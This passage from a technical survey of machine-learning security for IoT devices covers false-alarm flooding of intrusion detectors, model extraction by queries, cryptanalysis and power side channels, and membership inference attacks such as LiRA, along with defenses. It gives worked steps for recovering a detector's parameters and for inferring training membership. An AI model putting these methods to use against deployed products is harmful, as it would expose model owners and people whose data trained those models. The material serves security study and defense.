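Ahsan and Liu then tried adversarial training, adding padded messages labelled "benign" to the training data. All the retrained detectors recognised the padded messages, but they became worse at telling real attacks apart. In the detector they studied most closely, the share of attacks labelled correctly fell from 51% to 0% for port scans and from 92% to about 20% for SQL injection, an attack on databases. Overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%, because most of the test traffic was benign.

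Retraining had moved the boundaries between attack types. The detector now labelled port scans as traffic floods, and most SQL injections as password attacks. Before retraining, it had labelled most password attacks as SQL injections.

This is less serious than it sounds, because a port scan with the wrong label still raises an alert, though the analyst may start with the wrong response. Another of the four detectors did much worse, reaching an accuracy of about 52% after retraining, possibly because it used only 18 features.

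### Limits on alerts

A single device that sends one padded message per second would cause about 2,900 alerts per hour at the lowest success rate. That is more than any team could read, but software can merge repeated alerts about one device into a single case. Spreading a few alerts over each of many devices would work better for the attacker, but would require compromising those devices first.

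A limit on the total number of alerts would help the attacker, since false alarms could use up the quota before a genuine alert arrives. A separate limit for each device is safer. Ahsan and Liu point out that an attacker can raise false alarms from one device and carry out the real attack from another. With separate limits, those false alarms would not block alerts about the second device. Each limit still has to be low, because a team that can handle only three more alerts per hour would fall behind if one device could send five.

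Merging alerts also carries a risk, because an analyst who keeps finding harmless sensor readings may decide to ignore the device, and an attacker who controls it could then use it for a real intrusion. Repeated false alarms from one device are a reason to check whether someone has taken it over.

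## Model extraction by queries and from the device

Model extraction gives the attacker a copy or close imitation of a model. Unlike evasion, energy attacks and false alarms, which make a model fail, extraction leaves it working. The attacker can send inputs to the model and reconstruct it from the outputs, or take it from a device that contains it. A manufacturer that keeps its model in a data centre mainly has to guard against extraction by queries, but one that ships the model inside a camera has to guard against both methods.

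### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy's accuracy is the share of inputs that it labels correctly. Its fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Suppose a detector and its copy each label 95 out of 100 flows correctly. If they make the same five errors, the copy's fidelity is 100%. If their errors fall on ten different flows, they disagree on those ten, and the copy's fidelity is 90%.

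A competitor who wants a free product needs an accurate copy, while an attacker who plans to test evasive traffic on the copy needs fidelity, because the copy must share the original's mistakes. The strictest goal is functionally equivalent extraction. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a copy with the same raw output as the original for every possible input. Researchers achieved this for logistic regression in 2016 and for small neural networks in 2020.

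### Solving for the parameters

The 2016 result came from Tramèr and colleagues, who calculated the parameters of simple models from the confidence scores that prediction services returned. The example detector shows how. It computes z = 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃ − 1 from packet count, mean packet size and duration, and returns p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). An attacker who receives p can recover z:

z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

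Each answer gives the attacker one linear equation in the four unknown parameters, so four well-chosen queries are enough.

| Query (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Returned p | Recovered z |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.953 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.018 | −4 |

The first query sets every feature to zero, so its z is the bias, −1. Subtracting the bias from the other three values gives the weights 4, 2 and −3. A detector of this kind with 30 features would need 31 queries.

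An attacker who can reach the detector only by sending traffic can't produce a flow that has a duration but no packets. The attacker can instead use any four real flows that give four independent equations, but also needs to know how the detector measures and scales its features.

Rounding the scores offers limited protection. With two decimals, the detector returns 0.27, 0.95, 0.73 and 0.02, and the attacker calculates weights of about 3.94, 1.99 and −2.90. With these estimates, z for the malicious flow from earlier examples is 2.08 instead of 2.1. With one decimal, two of the scores become 1.0 and 0.0, for which z is infinite. The attacker then has to query closer to the decision boundary and gets rougher estimates. For example, querying (0.5, 0, 0) returns 0.7, which gives a first weight of about 3.4.

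### When the attacker sees only whether traffic passes

Many detectors return no score, so the sender learns only whether the gateway blocks the flow. The attacker can still find the boundary by repeated halving. If a flow with x₁ = 0 passes and one with x₁ = 1 is blocked, the attacker tries 0.5, then keeps testing the middle of whichever half contains the change. Ten such queries narrow the boundary's position to an interval about a thousandth wide.

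With the other features at zero, the example detector's answer changes at x₁ = 0.25. The score there is zero, so 0.25w₁ + b = 0 and w₁ = −4b, where b is the bias. In the same search along the second feature, the answer changes at x₂ = 0.5, so w₂ = −2b. Raising the third feature alone doesn't change the answer, because a longer duration only lowers the score. The attacker therefore starts from a flow that the gateway blocks, with x₁ = 0.5, and lengthens it until it passes at x₃ = 1/3, which gives w₃ = 3b.

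The attacker now knows the ratios between the parameters but not their size. Setting b to −1 gives the true weights, and setting it to −2 doubles them without changing which flows the model blocks. About 30 queries therefore give the attacker a copy that makes almost all the same decisions but may report different confidence scores. Many of these queries would also raise alerts, so the attack is easier to notice on a network than on a prediction service.

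### Training a substitute

An attacker can also send inputs to the target model, record its answers, and train a substitute model on the pairs. This works for almost any kind of model, and the substitute's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) doesn't need to be the same as the target's. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz used this approach in *Knockoff Nets* (2019) to build a reasonable imitation of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

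The substitute's accuracy depends on the inputs used to train it. On a gateway where one in every 1,000 flows is malicious, a random sample of 1,000 flows would contain one attack on average, and a substitute trained on it could learn to classify all traffic as benign. The attacker therefore needs examples of both classes, preferably including some near the decision boundary. Even then, the substitute can be accurate on ordinary inputs but differ from the original on unusual ones, which is a drawback for an attacker preparing evasive traffic.

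### Cryptanalytic extraction of neural networks

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated neural network extraction as a code-breaking problem, with the parameters as the secret key. Their attack uses a property of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units computes a piecewise linear function, and its slope changes wherever a unit switches on or off.

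Take a network with a single hidden unit, F(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x − 1). To look for a bend at x, the attacker computes

F(x + δ) + F(x − δ) − 2F(x).

With δ = 0.1, this is 2.4 + 1.2 − 3.6 = 0 at x = 0.8, where the function is straight. At x = 0.5 it is 0.6, so the function bends there. The unit's sum must be zero at the bend, so its weight is −2 times its bias. With many inputs, measuring the bend in each direction gives the relative sizes of the unit's weights.

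This does not determine the sign, since −2x + 1 is also zero at 0.5. In a deep network, the attacker has to work out separately on which side the unit is active. After doing so for every unit in a layer, the attacker can calculate that layer's output for any input and start on the next layer.

If the network returns only a label, the attacker can't see its surface, only the boundary between labels. This boundary also bends where a unit switches on or off, so the attacker collects points on the bends and works out which belong to the same unit. The first method for this setting, from 2024, took exponential time. A 2025 method took polynomial time in theory but was hard to carry out, partly because finding the signs took so many queries.

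Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, inferred the signs from points the attacker had already collected. This let them extract trained multilayer networks from labels alone, which they believe nobody had done before. An earlier demonstration had used an artificial network whose weights were not learned from data.

A month earlier, in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had applied a label-only attack to the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small, old image classifier. Convolutional layers, which most camera models rely on, slide the same small filters across an image. Chen and colleagues also cut the time needed to group 2,000 points by unit from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute.

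| Target | What the attacker sees | Queries | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example detector | Probability | 4 | All parameters |
| Example detector | Blocked or passed | About 30 | All parameters, up to a common scale |
| LeNet-5 | Raw scores | 164 million | Convolutional layers |
| LeNet-5 | Label | 2.1 billion | Convolutional layers |
| Network with four hidden layers of 16 units | Label | 5.3 billion | All units except those that are almost never active |
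| Network with six hidden layers of 16 units | Label | 106 billion | All units except those that are almost never active |

These query counts are very large for such small networks. The network with four hidden layers has about 13,500 parameters, so the attack used almost 400,000 queries per parameter. At 1,000 queries per second, this attack would take two months, and the attack on six layers would take more than three years. Against a camera that answers one query per second, the smaller attack would take about 170 years.

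The extracted copies gave the same label as the original on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs. Ito and colleagues used random noise as the test inputs, not pictures of the digits and clothes that the networks had learned to recognise. Agreement could be lower on real pictures, because these may switch on units that almost never switch on for noise.

The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input, and that the network computes with high precision. Liu, Ma and colleagues weakened the first assumption by showing that an attacker can infer the architecture of convolutional layers from the recovered weights. If a unit's non-zero weights cover a five-by-five square of the image, for example, the filter is five pixels wide, and the shift between neighbouring squares is the distance the filter moves at each step. They recovered the architecture of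 every network they tested, with few extra queries.

The other two assumptions rule out most IoT devices. An attacker in front of a camera cannot choose exact pixel values. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues write in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) that such attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic, whereas a microcontroller usually runs a model with 8-bit parameters. For now, a substitute model is the more realistic threat to a camera model behind a query interface. The parameters of a logistic regression are much easier to solve for exactly.

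### Models in a device's storage

Someone who owns a device can query its model many times without anyone counting the queries, but often doesn't need to. The device stores the model, and an attacker who can read the storage may find it as an ordinary file. Copying that file reproduces the model exactly and requires no mathematics.

The best evidence on how often extraction from the device works comes from phones. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Sun and colleagues found 1,468 apps with on-device models among almost 47,000 popular apps. In 41% of them, the developer had not protected the model. From 66% of the apps that did use protection, they extracted the models by fairly simple analysis of the running app. An app has to decrypt a model before using it, which leaves the model readable in memory.

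Similar figures for IoT products are not available, but the noRecognition clothing project described earlier extracted a detector from the software of commercial surveillance cameras.

### The copied Flock camera

In September 2026, a group calling itself stegan0gram took down a roadside camera made by Flock, a number-plate reader company, and copied nearly all the data inside. Cox (2026) reports in *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software* that the group shared the files with journalists. Flock had said that on-device encryption protected its cameras. According to Constantin (2026) in *Why just destroy them*, parts of the storage were unencrypted, and one held a key that unlocked much of the recorded video and images.

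TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that the hackers could read the clips, each a second or two long, and logs showing that the camera had taken about 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles in 21 days. The device also ran about 20 apps built by Flock. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted.

The reporting does not show that the group obtained a trained model. The camera almost certainly contains at least one, since its software detects people, vehicles, number plates and bicycles. That model could be among the copied files or in the part that stayed encrypted. TechSpot's list includes no model file. Flock appeared to read the plates on its servers, so the model for that task was probably never on the camera.

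Flock replied that removing its cameras is illegal, that nobody had reported the flaw through its disclosure process, and that it lacked the detail to assess the claims. An earlier vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47824* (2025), states that Flock's plate readers stored code unencrypted in software versions up to 2.2, and rates the severity as low, at 2.0. Flock also said of a researcher's findings in 2025 that they required physical access, but that requirement offers little protection to a camera on a pole in a public place.

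### Reading a model from physical signals

Even well-encrypted storage leaves side channels open. The chip must compute with the unencrypted weights, and its power draw depends on what it computes. An attacker can measure the power directly or hold a probe near the chip to pick up its electromagnetic emissions. The recording of one inference is called a trace.

The architecture is the easier part to recover. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes how convolutional layers appear in a trace as repeated patterns, ReLU functions as sharp spikes, and the final step that turns scores into probabilities as a smooth curve. Running times help reveal the size of a layer, and the IoT survey by Liu and colleagues notes that memory access patterns do too. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) used timing and electromagnetic signals to distinguish network architectures on a graphics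 processor made for edge devices.

To recover the weights, attackers use correlation power analysis, a method from attacks on encryption. They assume that the chip draws more power when the binary number it is handling contains more 1s. They feed in known inputs, calculate how many 1s the product of each input and each possible weight would contain, and check which weight best fits the power measurements.

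| Guessed weight | Products with inputs 1, 3 and 5 | Number of 1s in each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 9, 15 | 2, 2, 4 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25 | 2, 4, 3 |
| 7 | 7, 21, 35 | 3, 3, 3 |

If the power is lowest for the first input and highest for the second, 5 is the only one of these guesses that fits. But a weight of 10 would fit equally well, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. The attacker can often tell 5 from 10 at the next step, where the chip adds another product and the two weights give different sums. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker needs thousands or millions of traces and picks the guess whose predicted power correlates most strongly with the measured power.

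### From CSI-NN to Kraken

Batina and colleagues introduced this kind of attack on neural networks in *CSI-NN* (2019). They recovered the architecture and weights of small networks by holding an electromagnetic probe near the microcontroller running them. A microcontroller performs roughly one operation at a time, which keeps the signal for each weight fairly clean.

Later targets run many computations in parallel. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) mentions an attack on a highly parallel chip that extracted weights from the first two layers, but only for filters with one input channel and one output channel, whereas ordinary colour images have three input channels.

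TPUXtract, an attack that Kurian and colleagues published in 2025, targeted Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip that runs neural networks in devices. They used electromagnetic traces to recover each layer's type, size and settings, such as filter size and activation function, with 99.91% accuracy. The method also worked on previously unseen architectures. It did not recover the weights, so an attacker would still have to train the copy.

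BarraCUDA (2025) recovered weights from a graphics processor in Nvidia's Jetson series, which manufacturers use in robots and cameras. The attack needed millions of traces. It targeted the processor's general-purpose cores, whereas larger networks mostly run on Tensor Cores, specialised units that multiply blocks of numbers at once.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, attacked the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They modelled the power of a whole group of threads that use the same weight, whereas earlier work had modelled a single thread. They variously give the average number of traces needed as 100,000 and 300,000, both far fewer than BarraCUDA needed. In one example, about 10,000 traces were enough when they combined three signals that depended on the same weight.

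The conditions of this attack favored the attackers. Each result the processor stored depended on four 8-bit weights, but the attackers chose inputs that set three of the four products to zero, so they had to test only 256 guesses for each weight. Without control over the inputs, they would face about 4.3 billion combinations for each group of four weights, and Horvath and colleagues expect that the attack would need more traces. The attackers also placed the probe almost directly on the exposed chip.

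In an exploratory test, a signal from a desktop graphics card running a language model was still detectable from a metre away, through glass. Copying the model would take much more than detecting a signal, but the result suggests that attackers may not always need to open the device.

### How far side channels are from a complete model

According to Qaiss and colleagues, no attack has yet recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from a device. To investigate why, they simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements.

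Even this attacker needed more than 150,000 traces to copy a simple network exactly, although fewer than ten were enough to recover an encryption key. The number of traces needed for a working but inexact copy grew roughly exponentially with the number of layers, from 5,000 for a network with 8 layers to 20,000 for one with 11. For ResNet-18, a common image model with 21 layers to extract, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computing for that attempt cost more than $5,000.

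One reason is that a classifier discards information as it processes an input. By the later layers, many different pictures produce similar values, often zeros, but the attacker needs varied values to tell one guess from another. Realistic pictures produced more varied values than random inputs did.

Rounding is the other reason. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers just above 8 are spaced about 0.0078 apart. If the running sum is 8, it stays at 8 whether the next product is 0.003 or 0.002. The chip then handles the same number whichever of the two weights produced the product, so an attacker cannot tell the weights apart from the trace.

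Rounding also hides mistakes in the copy, and so do ReLU units, which turn every negative value into zero, whether it is right or wrong. A copy with many wrong weights can therefore match the original's accuracy. A partial copy can also be useful. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and trained the rest on labelled images. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer images they needed.

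Noise has the largest effect on the attack. A small amount raised the number of traces needed for the 8-layer network from 5,000 to about 200,000, and with four times as much noise, an attack using 800,000 traces failed. Qaiss and colleagues then estimated the noise in the BarraCUDA measurements and used 12.24 million traces to simulate an attack on a trained network. The simulated attack recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly, but only 1.74% of the second layer's.

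Under the same noise, an attack on a network with random weights had recovered 86% of the weights in the first layer and 76% in the second. But that simulation, like BarraCUDA, supplied the correct earlier weights at every step, which a real attacker doesn't have. Success rates from such tests therefore provide little evidence about whether an attacker could steal a complete product model.

Models on the cheapest devices may be easier to extract. Qaiss and colleagues simulated 16-bit decimal arithmetic and left open whether networks that use integers are easier to attack. Most models on microcontrollers use 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values and avoid the rounding described above. These models also tend to have fewer layers and run on simpler chips. If anyone soon extracts a complete model through a side channel, it will probably be a small one like these, although its theft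 may also harm its owner the least.

### Limits on queries

A rate limit can stop the cryptanalytic attacks but not the simplest ones. A camera that uploads one image per minute makes 1,440 queries a day, so its operator might allow 2,000. At that rate, the 5.3 billion queries for the four-layer network would take more than 7,000 years. The four queries needed to extract a logistic regression would fit under any practical limit. An attacker who wants 50,000 labelled images to train a substitute needs 25 days, or less than a day with 30 accounts.

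An operator can return only labels, with little downside if customers don't use the scores. This raised the number of queries needed for extraction from 4 to about 30 for the example detector, and from 164 million to 2.1 billion for LeNet-5. An operator can also add small random errors to the scores, but honest customers receive the errors too. Horvath and colleagues point out that none of these defenses affects an attacker who takes measurements from a purchased device.

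### Watermarks

A watermark helps an owner prove that a model is a copy. During training, the owner teaches the model to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, and later tries those inputs on the suspected copy. If an unrelated model had a one in ten chance of matching each answer, its chance of matching 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. For a detector with only two possible answers, that chance could be about one in a million.

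Watermarking takes few resources to run, but it doesn't prevent theft, and the owner must be able to query the suspected copy. It works better on stolen files, which contain the watermark, than on substitutes, which may never learn it if they are trained on ordinary inputs. It also won't expose an attacker who uses the copy only in private to prepare an evasion attack.

### Encryption and secure hardware

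Encryption protects a model only if the attacker can't find the key. The Flock camera stored a key in an unencrypted part of the same device. A better design keeps the key in a part of the chip that can use it but never releases it, and decrypts the model in memory that other programs can't read. This would stop most of the file copying described above, but the manufacturer has to pay for a suitable chip and manage keys for every unit it sells. If each device has a different key, an attacker who gets the key from one camera can't use it to unlock the others, although they all contain the same model.

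Limited memory is the main technical difficulty in encrypting models on small devices. A microcontroller normally reads parameters directly from storage as it needs them, and its working memory is often too small to hold a whole decrypted model. The device then has to decrypt the model piece by piece at every inference, which takes time and energy, or use hardware that decrypts data as it reads.

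A manufacturer can also keep its most valuable model on a server, as Flock appears to do for reading license plates, and accept the drawbacks of cloud inference described earlier.

### Masking

Masking splits each secret number into random pieces so that the chip's power draw is harder to link to the number, a protection that encryption and secure memory don't provide. For one inference the chip might represent the weight 64 as 23 + 41, and for the next as 90 − 26. It multiplies both pieces by the input and combines the results only in a protected form. The power at any one moment then depends on a random piece, so it no longer correlates with the true weight. An attacker can still combine measurements of both pieces, but this takes many more power traces.

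Multiplication and addition are easy to mask because the chip can handle the pieces of a masked value separately. ReLU is harder because the sign of a number depends on both pieces together. In *MaskedNet* (2020), Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu protected a small network on a programmable chip, after showing that 200 traces were enough to attack the unprotected version. Masking made inference 2.8 times slower and the circuit 2.3 times larger. Their next design, *BoMaNet*, added only 3.5% to the running time but made the circuit 5.9 times larger.

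*No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes adding side-channel protection to Edge TPUs, which manufacturers already use. The protection could still use too much energy for a battery-powered sensor. If energy use rose by the same factor as MaskedNet's running time, the coin cell that lasts nine months at one inference per second would last about three months.

Less demanding defenses degrade the attacker's measurements. A chip can perform its multiplications in a random order or run other circuits at the same time, and simulations by Qaiss and colleagues suggest that even modest noise multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs. The manufacturer can also disable test connections that let an owner feed exact numbers into the model, since Kraken relied on such inputs. These steps make sense only after the model file is secure, because an attacker who can copy the file doesn't need to measure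 the chip.

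## Membership inference

Membership inference targets a model's training data, unlike model extraction, which targets the model. The attacker already has a record, such as a day of electricity readings, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Most attacks are black-box and use the model's confidence scores.

### Why training leaves a trace

Training lowers the loss on the records in the training set, and on other records only to the extent that they resemble the training records. In the example detector, the training step on the malicious flow cut that flow's loss from 0.116 to 0.095.

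A network with a million parameters and a few thousand training records can fit each record individually, including mislabelled and odd ones, so it tends to be more confident on those records than on new ones. A detector with four parameters can't fit single flows this way, because changing any weight shifts the score of every flow. The gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data, known as overfitting, is a rough sign of how much the model leaks about which records were in its training set.

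Overfitting is only a rough sign of vulnerability to membership inference because some records affect a model much more than others. Removing one of thousands of similar walking patterns from a training set changes little, but if only one wearer uses a crutch, the model's behaviour on that pattern may depend entirely on whether that wearer's data was included. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were easier to attack with few false positives than networks trained on ImageNet, even though the CIFAR-10 networks overfitted much less.

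### From a loss threshold to shadow models

The simplest attack, which Yeom and colleagues proposed, calls a record a member if its loss is below a threshold:

ℓ(f(x), y) < τ.

Carlini and colleagues tested an attack that infers membership from low loss on a network trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with another 25,000 as non-members. The attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. An easy photograph has a low loss whether or not the network trained on it. High losses were more informative, since the 1% of photographs with the highest loss were all non-members.

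In 2017, Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. The attacker collects data similar to the target's, trains several models on random parts of it, and records which examples each model trained on. The attacker then trains a second classifier to distinguish members from non-members using the shadow models' outputs and each example's class, and applies it to the target's outputs. This attack takes far more computation than a loss threshold. It also treats all examples in a class alike, so a non-member that is easy to classify can be mistaken for a member.

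### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues solved this problem by using shadow models to measure how hard each record is. Their likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) has five steps:

1. Train many shadow models, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. Take each model's confidence p in the record's correct label and convert it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
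3. Compute the mean μ and variance σ² of φ for the models that trained on the record ("in") and for the others ("out").
4. Query the target model on the record and convert its confidence to φ in the same way.
5. Compute the ratio

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out),

and report a member if Λ exceeds a threshold.

N is the height of the bell curve with that mean and variance. A ratio of 90 means the observed confidence is 90 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not.

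Suppose an activity recogniser gives an ordinary walking pattern a φ of 4.5, or 98.9% confidence. Shadow models trained with the pattern average 4.5 and those trained without it average 4.0, with a variance of 1 in both groups, so Λ is 1.13. The recogniser gives the crutch user's pattern a φ of 2, or 88% confidence. Shadow models trained with that pattern average 2 and those trained without it average −1, again with a variance of 1, so Λ is 90. A loss threshold would rank the walking pattern as the likelier member, although its high confidence is almost no evidence of membership.

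The table gives results from the same paper for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Accuracy is the share of correct answers when half the candidates are members.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
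| Shadow models (2017) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

LiRA used 256 shadow models here. An "offline" version avoids training new models for every candidate record. It trains shadow models only on data without the record, then checks whether the target model's confidence in the record is unusually high by comparison. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack with the same number of models.

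### Cheaper and stronger attacks

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) reports that LiRA does little better than guessing with only two shadow models. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) introduced RMIA, which needs one to four shadow models. RMIA compares the candidate record with many random records from the same population, testing each time whether the target model's confidence favours the candidate more strongly. It reports the candidate as a member if the candidate passes enough of these tests.

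*Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascading attack that is probably the strongest later method. LiRA tests each candidate separately, but whether one candidate was in the training data can affect the evidence about another. Suppose a fault predictor is confident on two almost identical vibration readings. If one was in its training data, that may explain its confidence on both, which weakens the evidence that the other was there too.

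The cascading attack first runs an attack such as LiRA and labels the candidates with the highest confidence as members. It then trains new shadow models that all include these members, scores the remaining candidates again, and repeats until none can be labeled a member with enough confidence. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this raised LiRA's true positive rate more than fivefold at a false positive rate of 0.001%. Du and colleagues also propose a second attack for attackers who cannot train models on the candidates, which uses similar records instead.

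### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, because average accuracy does not show whether the attack identifies any members with confidence. For example, if half the candidates are members, an attack might identify 1% of the members with certainty and guess on everyone else. It would be certain of 0.5% of the candidates and right about half of the other 99.5%, so its accuracy would be 50.25%, barely better than guessing. Another attack could reach the same accuracy by being right 50.25% of the time on each candidate, without identifying any member with confidence.

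That measure can instead make an attack look too reliable when members are rare. Suppose an attack has a 1% true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, and one candidate in a thousand is a member. Among a million candidates, it finds 10 of the 1,000 members and wrongly flags 999 non-members. Its precision, the share of flagged candidates that are members, is about 1%. If half the candidates were members, the same attack would have a precision of about 91%.

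Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, gave LiRA 256 shadow models but made the other test conditions less favourable to it. They used standard methods to reduce overfitting, set the attack's threshold without access to the target's training data, and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members. LiRA's precision, otherwise near-perfect, often fell substantially. At very low false positive rates, repeated runs also flagged quite different sets of records, although the ranking of records by risk was more stable. An attacker who relies on a single run may therefore misidentify whose records were in the training data, even if the model does leak membership information.

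### Overlapping windows

Membership is harder to define for sensor data than for photographs, because a sensor produces a continuous stream that developers cut into windows, often with large overlaps. Suppose each window covers 120 hourly readings and a new one starts every hour, so consecutive windows share 119 readings. If the training set contains the windows that start at 9:00 and 11:00 but not the one that starts at 10:00, the 10:00 window is by definition a non-member, even though the model has trained on every reading in it.

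If an evaluator divides such windows at random into members and non-members, the two groups will contain near-copies of each other, and the attack could fail even if the model had memorised the household's habits. Dividing by household avoids this problem but changes what the test measures. Every non-member window now comes from a household outside the training data, so an attack can succeed by recognising the household, without detecting anything specific to one window.

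Membership inference can target a single window (record-level) or the person or household that supplied many windows (user-level). User-level membership is usually easier to infer because weak evidence from many windows adds up. If each of 50 independent windows multiplied the odds of membership by 1.1, together they would multiply the odds by about 117. Overlapping windows add less evidence because they are far from independent.

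### Brain signals and electricity use

Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested both kinds of membership inference. Their target models forecast either electricity use or EEG, the electrical activity of the brain. For each kind of data, they took 15,000 readings from each of 100 people or electricity customers, which covers about 20 months of hourly electricity use but only one minute of EEG. They divided each person's or customer's readings into 14,881 overlapping windows, each with 100 readings as input and the next 20 as the values to predict.

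Twenty of the 100 supplied the training data, and another 20 supplied the non-member data. The team stopped training early to limit overfitting. They compared an LSTM with N-HiTS, a newer and more accurate forecaster. A forecaster returns no confidence score, but an attacker who knows what happened next can use the forecast's error instead. The team adapted LiRA and RMIA in this way. They also built DTS, an attack that uses a neural network to estimate the probability of membership from the forecast and the actual readings.

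The table shows the best result for any attack with 64 shadow models.

| Data and target model | Training windows found at a 0.1% false positive rate | Training participants found with no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| EEG, N-HiTS | 23.3% | 100% |
| EEG, LSTM | 3.8% | 41% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 6.7% | 73% |
| Electricity, LSTM | 4.8% | 38% |

Testing only single windows would have badly understated the risk to participants. The more accurate forecaster leaked more in every case. Leakage fell as the number of participants grew, so a model trained on thousands of homes should reveal less about each home than one trained on 20.

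These attackers had two large advantages: they trained shadow models on the candidates' own records and had all of each candidate's windows. When they had to train on other people's data, the best user-level result for N-HiTS fell from 100% to 42% for EEG and from 73% to 13% for electricity. In a separate EEG test, a small fraction of a person's windows often sufficed, but those windows could still come from the training set. The study did not test the harder case of an attacker who has only readings recorded after training ended, such as last week's.

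Finding no false positives is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because each run had only 20 non-members. A threshold set just above the highest of 20 non-member scores would, on average, flag about one in 21 new non-members. If one household in a thousand was a member and an attack found 73% of members at that false-positive rate, only about 1.5% of the households it flagged would be members.

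The electricity results may not apply to homes. Johansson and colleagues call the customers households, but they kept only those whose four quarter-hour readings, in kilowatts, added up to between 200 and 2,000 on average. That is an average load of 50 to 500 kilowatts, while an ordinary home averages around one kilowatt or less, so the customers were more likely businesses or large buildings. The results do show leakage, but how well the attack works on a single home remains unknown.

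### Industrial and wearable systems

Many earlier attacks don't work on split inference because they need either the model's parameters or full access to the system's query interface. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Membership Inference Attack Against Collaborative Inference in Industrial IoT*, designed the first membership attack on such systems. Their method, transfer-inherit shadow learning, relaxes both requirements, and they report that it is highly effective across several datasets and settings.

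*Membership Inference Attacks Against Split Inference* considers a dishonest server that cannot query the complete model. An earlier attack in this setting ran the candidate record through a separate shadow model, which might behave differently from the target. The newer attack joins the real server layers to a substitute for the device's layers. The combined model can retain information about the original's training data. A manufacturer that gives the server part of its model may therefore also reveal some of its training data.

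*Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (2024) describes an attack on federated learning from wearables' motion data. The attacker saves the update that the target client (a participating device) uploads each time the server selects it for a training round. With some examples known to come from this client and others known to come from elsewhere, the attacker trains a classifier to separate the client's recordings from the rest of a mixed set. This reveals whose data a recording is, not just whether it was in the training set. The attacker must see individual uploads, which a customer with only the finished model cannot do.

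### When membership is sensitive

Membership inference reveals the most when everyone in the training data shares a private trait. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) gives the example of a model trained only on patients with a certain disease, where learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals that the person has the disease. The same would be true of a fall detector trained only on wearers with Parkinson's disease, or a load forecaster trained only on homes with medical equipment.

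*Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) counts any confirmed participation in healthcare or smart-meter data as a breach. That seems too broad for meters. If an electricity supplier trains on all its customers, membership reveals only that a household is a customer, which its neighbours could probably guess. The attacker must also already have the household's readings, which may themselves reveal when people wake, leave and return. Confirming that one benign network flow was in a detector's training data usually harms nobody either, though it might show that a certain device was once on the network where the data was collected.

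Membership inference also has legitimate uses. A developer can test a model for leakage before release, and a person can look for signs that a company trained on health data without permission. Because of the low precision described above, a positive result may be wrong in these cases too.

### Differential privacy

Reducing overfitting makes these attacks weaker but guarantees nothing. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the outcome of training. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

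Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible trained models. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions.

The inequality also limits every membership attack on that record, including ones that nobody has invented yet:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

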